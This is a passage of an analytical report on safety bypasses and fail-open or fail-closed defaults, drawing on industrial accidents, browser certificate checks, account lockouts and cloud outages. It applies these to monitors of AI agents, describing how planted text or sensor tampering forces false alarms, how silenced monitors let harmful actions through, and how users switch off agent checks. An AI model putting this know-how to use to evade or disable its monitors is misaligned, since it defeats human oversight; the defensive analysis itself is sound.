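In August 2008, a vessel exploded at Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, and two workers died. The vessel broke down leftover insecticide in hot solvent. Interlocks, which block an action until certain conditions hold, were supposed to keep the insecticide out until the vessel held enough solvent at a high enough temperature. The US Chemical Safety Board found that operators had bypassed these interlocks during start-up. The vessel's heater had long been too weak to reach the required temperature easily, so operators had come to use the bypass to get the unit running. The company had also started the unit before completing its safety review.

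Two of the plant rules would have applied, because nobody had properly analysed what could happen without the interlocks and nothing else prevented the insecticide from building up in a vessel that wasn't ready for it. The interlock was also blocking start-ups because of a heater problem that the company could have fixed, but operators removed the interlock instead.

The second case is the rail crash at Southall in September 1997, when a high-speed passenger train from Swansea to London passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing seven people. British trains had a warning system that sounded a horn in the cab at caution signals and applied the brakes if the driver didn't respond. On this train, staff had switched it off in the leading cab because it was faulty. The driver missed two caution signals and braked only when he saw the red one.

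The public inquiry, led by John Uff, blamed the driver's inattention and the organisations around him. The train company's maintenance system had failed to find and repair the fault, and the company had let the train run with the defective cab in front. Staff could have turned the train so that the working cab at the other end led. Railtrack, which managed the network, had no rule preventing normal service with the warning system isolated. The train at Southall therefore ran with no firm time limit on the isolation and no compensating measure, such as a second person in the cab or a lower speed. The American rule for trains with failed control equipment provides both by capping their speed until they reach a repair point.

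The evidence about the third case is weaker. Eleven people died when the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010. Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, later told a federal inquiry that the general alarm had been "inhibited". Sensors could still detect gas or fire and show it on a panel, but the alarm wouldn't sound across the rig unless somebody activated it. Williams said he had been told that managers didn't want false alarms waking people at three in the morning. Transocean, the rig's owner, said it had configured the alarm this way on purpose and that this was normal practice.

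It is unclear whether an automatic alarm would have saved anyone. If Williams was right about the motive, though, this case comes closest to the sequence an attacker would want, because false alarms led people to disable the automatic response. It also shows that a time limit on bypasses won't apply to an inhibited alarm if managers regard it as the normal setting rather than a bypass.

### How often users switch off an agent's checks

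Users of AI agents bypass protection far more often than these rules would allow. Anthropic published figures for Claude Code in August 2026:

| Behaviour | Share |
|---|---|
| Users who had turned on bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that started in bypass mode | 25% |
| Active command-line users who had written an allow-rule for shell commands (June 2026) | 49.5% |

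A shell command is a typed instruction to the computer's operating system, and an allow-rule lets the agent run matching commands without asking. Some allow-rules are sensible, such as one that permits only a project's tests, but most in Anthropic's data were much broader. About 5% of active command-line users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts a programming language such as Python. Anthropic regards the two as practically equivalent, since the agent can write a Python program that does almost anything. In HSE's terms, the Python rule works as an output override, although it looks like an input override. Only about 1.5% of these users had written allow-rules and kept them narrow.

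These figures don't show that false alarms led people to use the bypass. Claude Code asked for approval of routine actions as well as suspicious ones, so its prompts were more like routine sign-offs than alarms. The 62% figure also combines two very different choices, and somebody who tried bypass mode once counts the same as somebody who always uses it. Some sessions that started in bypass mode probably ran on isolated test machines, where the mode is reasonable. Anthropic also published the numbers to support its move to automatic monitoring.

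Still, the share of users with shell allow-rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. These users were reacting to ordinary interruptions, with no attacker adding to them. An attacker who can force trips would be pushing users to add allow-rules, which many already do.

### Which plant rules do agent tools follow?

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes its bypass mode in enough detail for a comparison:

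| Plant rule | Claude Code's bypass mode |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis first | None. A warning asks the user to accept responsibility, and later sessions skip it |
| Approval by a named authority | Users approve their own bypass, but an administrator can forbid the mode |
| Compensating measures | Advice to use an isolated machine without internet access; a few very destructive deletions still need approval |
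| Locked switch | The user must enable the mode at launch, and a project's own settings can't turn it on |
| Time limit | None. A user can make the mode the default for every session |
| Visible indication | A line in the status bar |
| Log | A transcript of the session, but no request for a reason or an end date |
| Check that protection is back | None; the next session can start in bypass mode again |

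Claude Code does best at limiting who can turn on its bypass mode. A project's settings can't activate the mode, so a stranger who adds a file to a public repository can't switch off protection for everyone who opens it. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code also refuses to start in this mode with full administrator rights unless it detects that it is running in an isolated environment. When the automatic monitor is on, it blocks the agent by default from launching another agent with its checks disabled.

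The remaining protection against deletions resembles a compensating measure. If the agent tries to erase the user's home directory in bypass mode, for example, the terminal asks for approval and denies the command if nobody answers within two minutes. After three unanswered prompts, it denies further deletions of this kind without asking. A user can remove this protection too, with a setting whose name includes the words "even more dangerously skip permissions".

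Bypass mode can also weaken protection that the user didn't mean to give up. Claude Code has a planning mode, in which the agent is supposed to propose changes without making them. In a terminal session where bypass is available, the agent's instructions still prohibit edits, but the software no longer blocks them. Whoever approves bypasses at a plant would want to know about a side effect like this first.

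The clearest gap is in limiting how long a bypass lasts. Claude Code's handling of broad allow-rules suggests a possible partial remedy. When a user turns on the automatic monitor, Claude Code suspends rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code, because those rules would skip the monitor. But it restores them as soon as the user switches to another mode, whereas a plant should restore protection when a bypass ends.

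Individual programmers have some excuse for using looser rules when an agent can reach only a disposable copy of a project. The agent can't cause much harm there, and a hazard analysis for every experiment would be excessive. That excuse doesn't apply to an agent with a company's payment card or access to its live database.

### Would strict rules prolong an attack?

A serious objection to strict bypass rules is that they can add to the damage a saboteur wants to cause. Suppose a saboteur plants text that makes the monitor block every order from a certain shop. If the office manager needs an analysis and two signatures before anyone may bypass the monitor, the agent stays idle while people fill in forms. But if bypassing is easy, a thief can trigger the same blocks, wait for the frustrated manager to turn the monitor off, and then send the gift-card order.

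A limited bypass can deal with both. The firm could decide in advance to let the manager bypass the monitor for four hours, for that shop only. During those hours, the payment system would accept only orders paid to the shop's known account and delivered to the firm's own address, up to $300 in total. The manager would see the order details from the payment system but not the text on the shop's page. Somebody else would have to approve an extension.

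Most of the planning then happens before an attack, so the manager can restore some service within minutes. The limits also change the decision itself. Suppose that an afternoon without orders costs the firm $200. If the card allows $5,000 of spending, the bypass is worthwhile only when the chance that a thief will exploit it is below 200/5,000, or 4%. With the $300 limit, it is worthwhile up to 200/300, or about 67%. (Both figures assume that a thief would take the full amount.)

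The spending limit matters more than the time limit in this example. Emergencies in a plant arrive at random, so shortening a bypass from 72 hours to eight makes an emergency during the bypass nine times less likely. But an attacker who has forced the bypass may need only a few minutes. Time limits still help against attackers who aren't watching closely, and when people forget to turn the protection back on.

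An agent's compensating measures also have to withstand the attack that tripped the monitor. A spending cap or a fixed list of recipients can do this because, unlike a second language model, it doesn't read the page containing the attack. If no such measure exists, the task should stay stopped.

A saboteur can also force another trip as soon as the first bypass ends, and a manager who approves a new bypass each time will soon be running without a monitor. The 2003 process standard requires plants to monitor the causes of false trips and modify the system where necessary. The purchasing firm could automatically assign someone to look for planted text on the shop's page after a second request to bypass the same check. That person should also submit a fake gift-card order to confirm that the monitor blocks it before returning the agent to normal service.

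## What have computer networks learned about checks that attackers can block?

Plant and railway engineers mostly designed their defaults for worn parts, broken wires and human error. People who secure computer networks expect break-in attempts, but they have also chosen defaults that helped attackers. Browsers accepted website certificates they couldn't check, so an attacker could get a bad certificate accepted by blocking the check. Login systems locked accounts after a few wrong passwords, which let strangers lock out the owners.

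### The certificate check that attackers could switch off

When a browser opens a secure website, the site presents a certificate. This is a statement, signed by a company called a certificate authority, that a certain cryptographic key belongs to the site's domain name. Anyone who steals the site's private key can impersonate the site until the certificate expires, so the authority can revoke the certificate early. The browser then needs a way to check whether the certificate has been revoked.

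For years, browsers asked the authority while connecting whether a certificate had been revoked, usually through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), a blog post by Adam Langley, a Google engineer who worked on Chrome, explains the two defaults for a browser that gets no answer. With "hard-fail", it rejects the certificate, so it fails closed. With "soft-fail", which browsers used, it accepts the certificate and fails open.

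Langley argued that this made the check useless. To exploit a stolen key, an attacker has to intercept traffic between the victim and the site, for example by running a fake Wi-Fi hotspot. The browser's request to the authority goes through the same hotspot, so the attacker can block it, and the browser then accepts the revoked certificate. A government that controls the cables into a country can do this to everyone there.

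Some attackers can intercept only the traffic to the site, for instance by hijacking its domain name, so they can't block the revocation check. But they can present a signed "still valid" answer that they saved before the revocation, since these answers stay valid for days. They can also use their control of the domain to get new certificates from other authorities.

In an earlier ImperialViolet post, *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), Langley compared soft-fail to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". Successful checks also took about 300 milliseconds at the median and nearly a second on average, and they revealed to the certificate authority which site the user was visiting.

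Browser makers had good reasons not to switch to hard-fail. Hotel Wi-Fi often blocks everything except its own login page, which may also need a certificate check. Authorities' servers sometimes fail. And if every browser required an answer, an attacker could take down many websites by flooding one authority's servers.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one check in 100 fails for innocent reasons and one visit in a million meets an attacker with a revoked certificate. In a million visits, hard-fail would block about 10,000 harmless visits to stop one attack. By the break-even formula used earlier for stalled monitors, hard-fail is worthwhile only if a successful attack does more than 10,000 times as much harm as a blocked visit.

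Not everyone accepted this reasoning. *Why hasn't revocation been fixed?*, from the security company Gibson Research Corporation, reports that the company's staff had used Firefox's optional hard-fail setting without a single problem since it first appeared. Hard-fail can therefore work for some users. But attackers have little reason to target the authorities' servers when the setting is off by default, so the staff's experience doesn't show what would have happened if every browser had used it.

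GRC also defended soft-fail. In ImperialViolet's (2014) paraphrase, GRC argued that a user may download a list of revoked certificates on a safe network and still have it when an attack comes. This works only if the user has fetched the right list in time, but browser makers found a way to make that routine.

### Replacing the live question

Chrome began to receive a list of important revocations through its normal update system. An attacker only has to block a live check during the attack, but has to block these updates from the moment of revocation. If the authority revoked a certificate 30 days ago, the attacker must have blocked the victim's updates for all 30 days.

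Chrome's list covered only about 35,000 of four million revocations, or roughly 1%, according to Mozilla's *CRLite*, a 2025 article about Firefox's replacement for live checks. Picking out the important revocations is difficult because about half come without a reason. Firefox therefore downloads a compressed record of all revocations that appear in public certificate logs and updates it every 12 hours. This takes about 300 kB a day, compared with 300 MB for the authorities' full lists. As the share of checks using the new system rose from zero to 80%, the median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds.

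Another approach, OCSP stapling, was to have the website obtain a recent signed statement from the authority and send it with its certificate. Marking a certificate "Must-Staple" means the browser should require that statement, which amounts to hard-fail. According to Helme, in *Let's Encrypt to end OCSP support in 2025*, Must-Staple never became popular because it made a site's availability depend on a server the site didn't control.

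Short-lived certificates avoid the question almost entirely. If a certificate lasts six days, a stolen key is useful for at most six days, and the browser only has to check the expiry date. Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, now offers certificates that last about this long. The industry's maximum certificate lifetime fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026 and is due to fall to 47 in 2029.

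An expired certificate still makes the connection fail closed, but this is much harder for an attacker to cause. If a site replaces its six-day certificate every three days, an attacker would have to block renewal for three days to take the site offline.

Let's Encrypt switched off its OCSP service in August 2025. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason. The weakness of soft-fail had been public for over a decade by then, so the security argument alone evidently wasn't enough to end the live check.

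### Locking out the owner of an account

Many login systems lock an account after several wrong passwords to stop people from guessing. *CAPEC-2*, an entry in MITRE's catalogue of attack methods, describes how an attacker can use this protection to lock out the legitimate user. This is equivalent to a forced trip in a monitor. If five wrong passwords lock an account for 30 minutes, 240 wrong passwords a day are enough to keep the owner out.

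In *Account Lockouts*, Liu, Squires and colleagues tested whether an attacker could keep an account locked at a multinational company that had agreed to take part. They sent about 200 wrong passwords a minute to a test account, using only 13 kB of traffic per second, and the account stayed locked until they stopped. They also found login pages exposed to the same attack at 765 of the Fortune 1000 companies and 616 of 1,066 universities. They didn't try to lock accounts at those organisations, so the study doesn't show how many attacks would have worked there.

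With single sign-on, an employee uses one account for many services, so locking that account on the company's own directory server can also shut the employee out of all of them.

The simplest remedy is to make account lockouts temporary. *NIST 800-53 AC-7*, a US government security control reproduced by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, says automatic lockouts usually expire because of the risk of denial of service. This helps against brief attacks, but an attacker with a script can lock the account again as soon as it reopens.

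Delays slow repeated attacks. In its July 2025 digital identity guidelines, NIST suggests a wait after each failed attempt that grows from, say, 30 seconds to an hour. If the wait doubles each time until it reaches an hour, 100 wrong guesses take nearly four days. The service can also use the user's location, network address or browser to treat a familiar login differently from a stranger's.

NIST still requires services to disable a password after at most 100 consecutive failed login attempts, and the owner must then register it again. A patient attacker could reach that limit, although a successful login by the owner should reset the count.

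Requiring a second factor, such as a code from a phone, doesn't necessarily stop attackers from locking accounts. The Microsoft system that Liu and colleagues studied checks the second factor only after a correct password, so an attacker can still lock an account by deliberately entering wrong passwords.

Their own solution was to keep separate counts of failed logins. A device that has logged in before can present a token, or the user can add a private code to the username. Logins with either one have their own limit, so a stranger can use up the public limit without blocking them. The code can be as simple as an employee number because anyone who learns it still needs the password to get in. That person could use up the second limit too, but the administrator can change the code.

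### Filters that sit in the traffic

An inline intrusion prevention system inspects network traffic as it passes through and drops anything that looks like an attack. A power failure in the system would cut off the network behind it, so many have a hardware bypass, a relay that connects the incoming cable directly to the outgoing one when the power fails or the software stops responding. Unlike a railway relay, which turns the signal red when it loses power, the bypass fails open and lets all traffic through uninspected.

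A bypass relay works well when a power supply burns out. But if an attacker can send traffic that crashes the inspection software, the relay gives them an uninspected connection. Disabling the bypass prevents this, but then anyone who can crash the machine can cut off the network.

Attackers can also exploit the alarms. In 2001, a tool called Stick used the published rules of Snort, a popular open-source intrusion detector, to generate harmless packets that each set off an alarm. An attacker could then hide a real attack among the false alarms. Automatic blocking made things worse, because an attacker could forge a business partner's address on a suspicious packet and cause the system to block that partner.

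Snort's developers responded by letting it ignore packets that didn't belong to an established connection. An attacker who forges an address normally doesn't receive the replies needed to complete a connection, so this stopped the false alarms that were easiest to trigger. Attackers could still trigger alarms by connecting from their own addresses and sending suspicious traffic.

### Google Cloud, June 2025

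Service Control, which failed in the Google outage, checks whether requests from customers' software are authorised, comply with policy and stay within usage limits (quotas). Ventrata, a customer whose own checkout was failing, reproduces Google's incident report in its notice *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

In late May, Google added a new quota check to Service Control. Google released the code one region at a time, but the check ran only with a certain kind of policy, and none existed during the release. On 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the database. Google's systems copied the policy around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed repeatedly in every region.

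Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and finished disabling the faulty check within 40. Some larger regions took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover because the restarting programs together overloaded the database they shared. The outage also took down Google's system for reporting outages, so customers waited about an hour for the first notice.

Google promised to divide Service Control into separate parts that fail open, so that the service could keep serving requests when one check failed. Failing open makes sense for quotas, since the likely result is that some customers briefly exceed their limits. It would be dangerous for authorisation, because a stranger could gain access to a customer's data. Google's report doesn't specify which checks will fail open.

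Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for many websites, had an outage on the same day. *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025* (Hartman and Desai, 2025) traces it to a storage system that relied partly on an outside cloud provider. The report doesn't name the provider, but Cloudflare's outage began minutes after Google's.

Cloudflare's Access service, which checks who may log in to a company's applications, couldn't retrieve users' identities and rejected every login that depended on them. Its Gateway service, which filters traffic, also failed closed so that nothing could get around customers' rules. The emergency override that let users disconnect from Cloudflare's network relied on the same storage and failed as well.

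Cloudflare did relax one check. Turnstile, which websites use to keep out bots, normally accepts each proof of a passed test only once. Staff switched off the calls to the failed storage so that visitors could continue, which meant an attacker could have reused an old proof, though a bot still couldn't pass a new test. For Access and Gateway, Cloudflare announced fixes to the storage rather than the default. *Redesigning Workers KV for increased availability and faster performance* (2025) describes how Cloudflare later rebuilt the storage system.

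### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare's larger outage, on 18 November 2025, began in its bot-detection software. Cloudflare (2025) explained that a machine-learning model gives each request a bot score, using a configuration file that the company updates every few minutes. A change to database permissions filled this file with duplicate entries. The software allowed at most 200 entries, and when the file exceeded that limit, the program that routes customers' traffic crashed.

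For about three hours, most of the traffic that normally passes through Cloudflare's core network failed, in what the company called its worst outage since 2019. Customers on the newer version of its routing software got errors. The older version kept working, but it gave every request a bot score of zero in place of the missing score. Customers on that version who blocked likely bots therefore blocked many real people as well.

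Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack, partly because the network kept recovering and failing again as good and bad files alternated. Staff at Petro Rabigh had made the opposite mistake and taken an attack for a mechanical fault. Cloudflare's security checks also slowed the repair by blocking staff from the tools they needed. Many customers couldn't log in to change their settings either, because the login page used Turnstile, which was also down.

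Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the company's plan to prevent similar outages, argued that a failed bot detector should let traffic pass. A second outage on 5 December made the case more urgent. Cloudflare (2025) reported that staff had switched off an internal testing tool while rolling out protection against a newly discovered vulnerability. Nobody had used the off switch on the type of rule involved before, and it triggered an old programming error. Sites that accounted for 28% of the company's web traffic went down for about 25 minutes.

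By May 2026, Cloudflare had changed its defaults so that its software keeps using the last good configuration file if a new one is unreadable, which the company calls "fail stale". If there is no good file, each product fails open or closed depending on whether reduced service is better than none. Bot detection fails open, because Cloudflare considers letting in some unwanted bots much better than having a website go offline. The company also created backup ways for staff to reach 18 key services and practised using them with more than 200 people.

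An outage in February 2026 involved a control closer to an agent monitor, the safety filter for Google's Gemini models. A configuration change disrupted the filter, which in effect failed closed, and many requests to the models returned errors for nearly two hours. Google Cloud promised better testing of changes and better alerts, but did not announce that the filter would fail open in future. Certain requests triggered the failure, so someone who knew which ones might have been able to cause it deliberately.

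### When failing open is reasonable

Both bot detection and certificate checks failed open in the end, but the risks differ. A bad internal file disabled the bot detector, and an outsider had no obvious way to create one. Anyone with a fake hotspot could disable a certificate check for just the connection they wanted to attack. Failing open is reasonable when attackers can't cause the failure, or when they gain little from it, as with a quota.

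The same check can need different defaults in different settings. Langley thought soft-fail was still worthwhile for checking the signature on a program that arrives by email. Someone who can email the victim usually can't intercept the victim's network traffic, so the certificate check will normally get through.

Cloudflare's decision to fail open could look worse if attackers learn to crash its bot detector from outside. The company has announced the decision, which gives people who run bots a reason to try. The outages offer little evidence about deliberate attacks, because both companies were recovering from accidents.

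Where attackers could already cause the failure, the more durable fixes reduced reliance on a live answer. Firefox looks up revocations in its own copy of the data, and short-lived certificates expire without a live check. Cloudflare's use of its last good file offers similar protection against accidental faults. All of these depend on information that can be prepared in advance. A certificate authority knows which certificates it has revoked before a browser connects, but an agent's monitor often has to judge an action that nobody has seen before.

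## Where should the blocking threshold sit when alarms can be forced?

Operators usually choose a blocking threshold by weighing the harm from false alarms against the harm from missed attacks. This works well when false alarms are accidental. When attackers can trigger false alarms deliberately, raising the threshold may do little to prevent them, and past records become a poor guide to how much harm they will cause.

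### The ordinary rule

The break-even formula used earlier for timeouts also applies to an action that the monitor has managed to assess. Let *p* be the probability that the action is harmful, *H* the loss if a harmful action runs, and *D* the cost of blocking a legitimate one. Blocking is cheaper when

*p* > *D* / (*D* + *H*).

If *H* is $50,000 and *D* is $50, the threshold is 50/50,050, or about 0.1%. The operator should then block an action even when it is 99.8% likely to be harmless.

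A monitor that follows this rule will produce mostly false alarms even when it works properly. Suppose 100 of a million actions are harmful, and the monitor flags 90% of the harmful actions and 5% of the harmless ones. It flags 90 harmful actions and about 50,000 harmless ones, so only 0.18% of the flagged actions are harmful. Blocking them all is still worthwhile, because it costs $2.5 million and prevents $4.5 million in losses.

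Default thresholds can be far from the right value. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing groups of agents, includes a monitor that gives each message or tool call a suspicion score from 0 to 1 and blocks at 0.5 by default. If the score were a probability, 0.5 would be right only if blocking a legitimate action did as much damage as running a harmful one. But the score is a language model's rating, and actions rated 0.5 may be harmful far more or less than half the time. An operator has to check how often actions with a given score were harmful in past cases before treating the score as a probability.

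The value of *D* also depends on what an alarm does. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests a detector for tool calls that leak information. The detector catches most leaking calls at a threshold that flags 5% of calls in harmless control tasks. An alarm that stops the whole agent needs a stricter threshold, because one false alarm ends the task. At that threshold, the detector catches only 26% of leaking episodes by the first leak.

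### When an attacker can raise the score

Now suppose a saboteur can give a harmless action any score. In the example, forcing trips on another 20,000 harmless actions would cost the operator $1 million. Raising the threshold would let more of the 100 harmful actions through but wouldn't prevent the forced trips, because the saboteur can give the harmless ones the highest score. The forced trips add the same cost at every threshold that still blocks anything, so the best threshold doesn't change.

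The forced trips do make each alarm less informative. With 40,000 of them, the monitor flags about 90,000 actions, of which 90, or 0.1%, are harmful. With more forced trips than that, an operator following the ordinary rule would ignore every alarm. This would help thieves, who would soon send more than 100 harmful actions per million. An estimate of *p* from a period of forced trips is therefore a bad reason to switch off a monitor.

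Real attackers often have less control over the score. Text that Zhang and colleagues planted at random positions made GPT-4o reject only 12% of harmless requests. If an attacker can push scores no higher than 0.6, a threshold of 0.7 prevents forced alarms. But raising the threshold also lets through every harmful action that scores between the old threshold and the new one, and the benefit lasts only until the attacker finds better text.

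### When an attacker silences the monitor

When a monitor returns no score, the default determines whether the action runs. Let *q* be the chance that whoever silenced the monitor has a harmful action ready. Failing open loses *qH* on average. Failing closed loses *D*, because the agent's legitimate work stops whether or not a harmful action was waiting. The two losses are equal when *q* = *D*/*H*, which is again 0.1% here.

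If all timeouts are accidental, failing open looks much better. When one action in 10,000 is harmful, each timeout costs $5 on average under fail open and $50 under fail closed. But if a thief with a harmful action ready causes one timeout in 100, the average cost of failing open rises to about $505 per timeout.

The ordinary fault rate has little bearing on whether a monitor should fail open or fail closed, because each extra fault does harm either way. Making the monitor more reliable reduces the total harm, but it also removes accidental timeouts, so attackers cause a larger share of those that remain.

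Past stalls are a poor guide to *q*, because the default affects which attackers bother to stall the monitor. An operator whose monitor fails closed may find almost no harmful actions among the stalled ones and wrongly conclude that failing open would be safe.

A better comparison uses the attacks each default would attract. Suppose thieves with a harmful action ready would cause 5% of the stalls under fail open. Each stall would then cost $2,500 on average, so failing closed would be cheaper unless it attracted more than 50 times as many stalls. The web-shop experiment can't supply these figures because the researchers staged every attack.

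### When many small stoppages add up

At these prices, 1,000 blocked actions cost as much as one harmful action. A saboteur who blocks a single order does little damage, but halting 200 agents that each take ten actions an hour costs the operator $100,000 an hour, as much as two harmful actions.

If one stall blocks *n* legitimate actions, failing closed loses *nD* and the break-even value of *q* becomes *nD*/*H*. This reaches 1 when *n* is 1,000, so above that number failing open loses less even if the attacker certainly has a harmful action ready. This assumes only one harmful action gets through. If the planted text can make each of the 200 agents take a harmful action, the loss from failing open also grows with the fleet, and the case for failing open weakens or disappears.

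*Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026) proposes a control system in which each site that runs agents must regularly obtain confirmation from a central authority, and the site blocks every action if it can't do so within a set period. The proposal acknowledges that an attacker can halt all the agents in the affected zone by keeping the network cut, for example by jamming it. It recommends several routes to the authority and backup servers in other places. These make an outage harder to cause, but an outage still blocks every action.

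How long a stoppage lasts matters as much as how many agents it affects. *Securing Signal-free Intersections against Strategic Jamming Attacks* (2022) models an operator who can pay for faster recovery, through backup sensors or repair staff, and an attacker who pays for each attack. If attacks begin at rate *λ* once service is back and recovery happens at rate *μ*, the system spends a share *λ*/(*λ* + *μ*) of its time under attack. If recovery takes one day and the next attack begins nine days later, on average, that share is 10%. Halving the recovery time reduces it to about 5%, and the operator doesn't have to accept more missed attacks.

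### ConfGuard: 96% of queries forced to a human

*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) quantifies the harm from forced alarms for an agent that looks after industrial machinery. The agent reads sensor data, looks up procedures and raises work orders. A separate model predicts how many operating cycles a machine has left, and ConfGuard passes the case to a person when that prediction looks physically impossible.

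The check relies on the fact that a machine's remaining life can't increase and falls by at most one cycle per cycle of use. If the model predicted 80 remaining cycles ten cycles ago, it should predict about 70 now, so a prediction of 20 or 110 is suspicious. ConfGuard compares each new prediction with the machine's last 30 accepted predictions, carried forward to the present. The score measures how far the new prediction violates these limits, and the monitor escalates when the score exceeds a threshold.

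The operator chooses the false-alarm rate, and calibration turns it into a threshold. If the threshold is set by scoring many clean windows (stretches of 30 cycles of sensor data without an attack) so that 5% of them exceed it, the false-alarm rate in use can be higher than 5%. In a version that used only the last five predictions, a threshold set this way escalated 14% of clean windows. Consecutive windows share 29 of their 30 cycles. A rejected prediction also stays out of the machine's history, so one false alarm can lead to a run of them.

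ConfGuard instead runs the complete monitor over the whole record of each machine in a calibration set. For a candidate threshold, let *Lᵢ* be the largest share of machine *i*'s windows that the monitor escalates at that threshold or any higher one. With *m* machines and a target rate *ρ*, ConfGuard picks the lowest threshold for which

(*L*₁ + … + *Lₘ* + 1) / (*m* + 1) ≤ *ρ*.

The extra 1 allows for a new machine on which every window trips the monitor. Even with no false alarms in the calibration set, the left side is 1/(*m* + 1), so a 5% target needs at least 19 machines and a 1% target needs 99. The method then guarantees the target on average for machines that resemble those in the set, but not for the worst machine.

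The monitor escalated 2.7% of 10,196 clean windows from 100 simulated engines, below the 5% target. In tests with the full agent, it escalated 8% of clean decisions because those tests used engines that were already wearing out, whose remaining life is harder to predict.

Arunkumar and colleagues then tested an attacker who wanted to cause disruption. By making small changes to the sensor readings, the attacker forced the system to escalate 96.1% of queries to a person. The researchers price an escalation at $45, for half an hour of a maintenance planner's time, so the attack cost an average of $43 per decision in labour and led to no useful maintenance. They price a missed failure at $50,000, about as much as 1,160 of these decisions.

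This attack requires access to the sensor data, so a stranger with a web page couldn't carry it out. Text planted in a maintenance manual can't trip this check either, since the life prediction doesn't use the manual. Such text can still mislead the agent, so ConfGuard also compares the urgency of each proposed work order with the urgency that the predicted life warrants. If the two differ, the agent gets one retry before the case goes to a person. Without the retry, ConfGuard escalated 46% of clean decisions, mostly because the agent's model often failed to follow the urgency rule. But the retry also raised the success rate of one sensor attack from 8% to 12%.

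A different threshold would not have solved the problem. The researchers varied the target rate for the five-prediction version against a patient attacker who makes healthy engines look close to failure:

| Target false-alarm rate | Clean windows escalated | Added labour per decision | Healthy windows on which the patient attacker could succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | $0.00 | 100% |
| 5% | 3.0% | $1.33 | 86.8% |
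| 10% | 6.4% | $2.90 | 84.0% |
| 20% | 16.5% | $7.44 | 77.5% |

At the 1% target, there were too few engines for calibration, so the threshold became infinite and the monitor never escalated anything. This is the only setting in the table certain to prevent forced escalations, but it lets the patient attacker succeed every time.

Arunkumar and colleagues point out that the attack is easy to detect because an operator will see nearly every query escalated, whereas a subtler attack could mislead the agent unnoticed. But detecting the attack doesn't get the agent working again, and staff still have to find any real failures among the false alarms.

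They also argue that the operator knows from calibration how many escalations to expect, so a much higher rate across the fleet is evidence of an attack. This should work when the attacker targets every machine. But an attacker who trips the monitor constantly on one machine in 100 would raise the fleet's rate only from 2.7% to about 3.6%. The researchers propose a detector based on the escalation rate and a limit on escalations per machine, but they tested neither and say that ConfGuard doesn't defend availability.

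### Thresholds in game theory

The ordinary rule comes from decision theory, which treats the rate of attacks as fixed. *Configuration of Detection Software* (Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, 2004) compared it with a game-theoretic approach, in which fraudsters respond to the detector's settings. The game-theoretic approach usually cost firms less, because the ordinary rule often made the detector too strict or too lax. But the game-theoretic approach requires estimates of what fraudsters gain and lose, which are hard to make, whereas the ordinary rule needs only a fraud rate. *Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory*, a reply in the same journal, argues that decision analysis can handle strategic opponents just as well in many settings.

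*Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues, 2016) studies a city water network where attacks do more damage when demand is high. The operator sets the detector's threshold, and the attacker, who knows it, then picks the most damaging hour to start. The operator's loss is the cost of investigating false alarms plus the damage done before detection.

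With one threshold for the whole day, the lowest possible loss was 181.86 units. Letting the threshold vary cut this by 24%, to 138.88, even after including a penalty for each change. The best schedule made the detector very sensitive around midday, when demand peaked, and almost insensitive in the morning. Under the ordinary rule, a larger *H* similarly lowers the threshold, so an agent monitor should be stricter about a $50,000 transfer than about a toner order. But the attacker in the water-supply model gains nothing from a false alarm. A saboteur who knew the schedule would find alarms easiest to force at midday, when stopping the water supply would also do the most harm.

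A fixed threshold has another weakness. In *Simulation of Attacker Defender Interaction in a Noisy Security Game* (2022), an attacker who knows the threshold and can see the number of alerts continues until the count reaches the limit, then stops. The defender's costs are the reverse of those in the $50,000 example. Shutting down without an attack is so expensive that the defender waits until an attack is nearly certain.

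Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, conclude that the defender should choose the threshold at random from a calculated range, so that attackers can't settle just below it. In their model, the attacker earns a reward from every attack, detected or not, and incurs a fixed penalty if detected. They point out that this fits a malicious app that makes money before the app store removes it, but not a spam filter that catches a message before anyone reads it. A monitor that blocks actions before they run is more like the spam filter, so their result applies more directly to checks on actions that have already happened.

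Their model also treats normal behaviour as "random and exogenous", so neither side can influence it. False alarms count against the defender, but the attacker can't cause any. The same gap appears in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019), which draws false alerts from a fixed distribution, and in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (2026), where they come from ordinary congestion. *MEMSAD* (2026) applies a threshold game to the memory of AI agents, but its attacker also wants only to evade detection. These models can help an operator set a threshold against attackers who want to avoid alarms, but not against those who want to trigger them. Randomising the threshold wouldn't stop an attacker who can reach the highest score.

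### Models in which attackers cause the alarms

In *Two Can Play That Game*, Shah, Sinha and colleagues (2018) worked with the US Army Research Lab to model an attacker who deliberately overloads the people reviewing alerts. The security centre they studied received about 1,919 alerts an hour and could inspect 1,920. It could also call in extra analysts for up to 28,800 more inspections over two weeks. The simulated attacker sent additional alerts to try to push the average wait above four hours.

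The attacker failed when the additional alerts did not outnumber the spare inspections. But the defender could call in extra analysts only in blocks of 60 inspections, and in the original model the attacker also sent alerts in blocks of 60. Without that restriction, the attacker could send a few alerts and force the defender to use a whole block. The reserve held only 480 blocks, and once they were gone the attacker could overwhelm the centre. Shah and colleagues retrained the defender's strategy against this attack and then found no other attack that worked.

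This result suggests that an operator should keep at least as much spare review time as an attacker can use up. That is difficult when one planted text can trip many agents' monitors.

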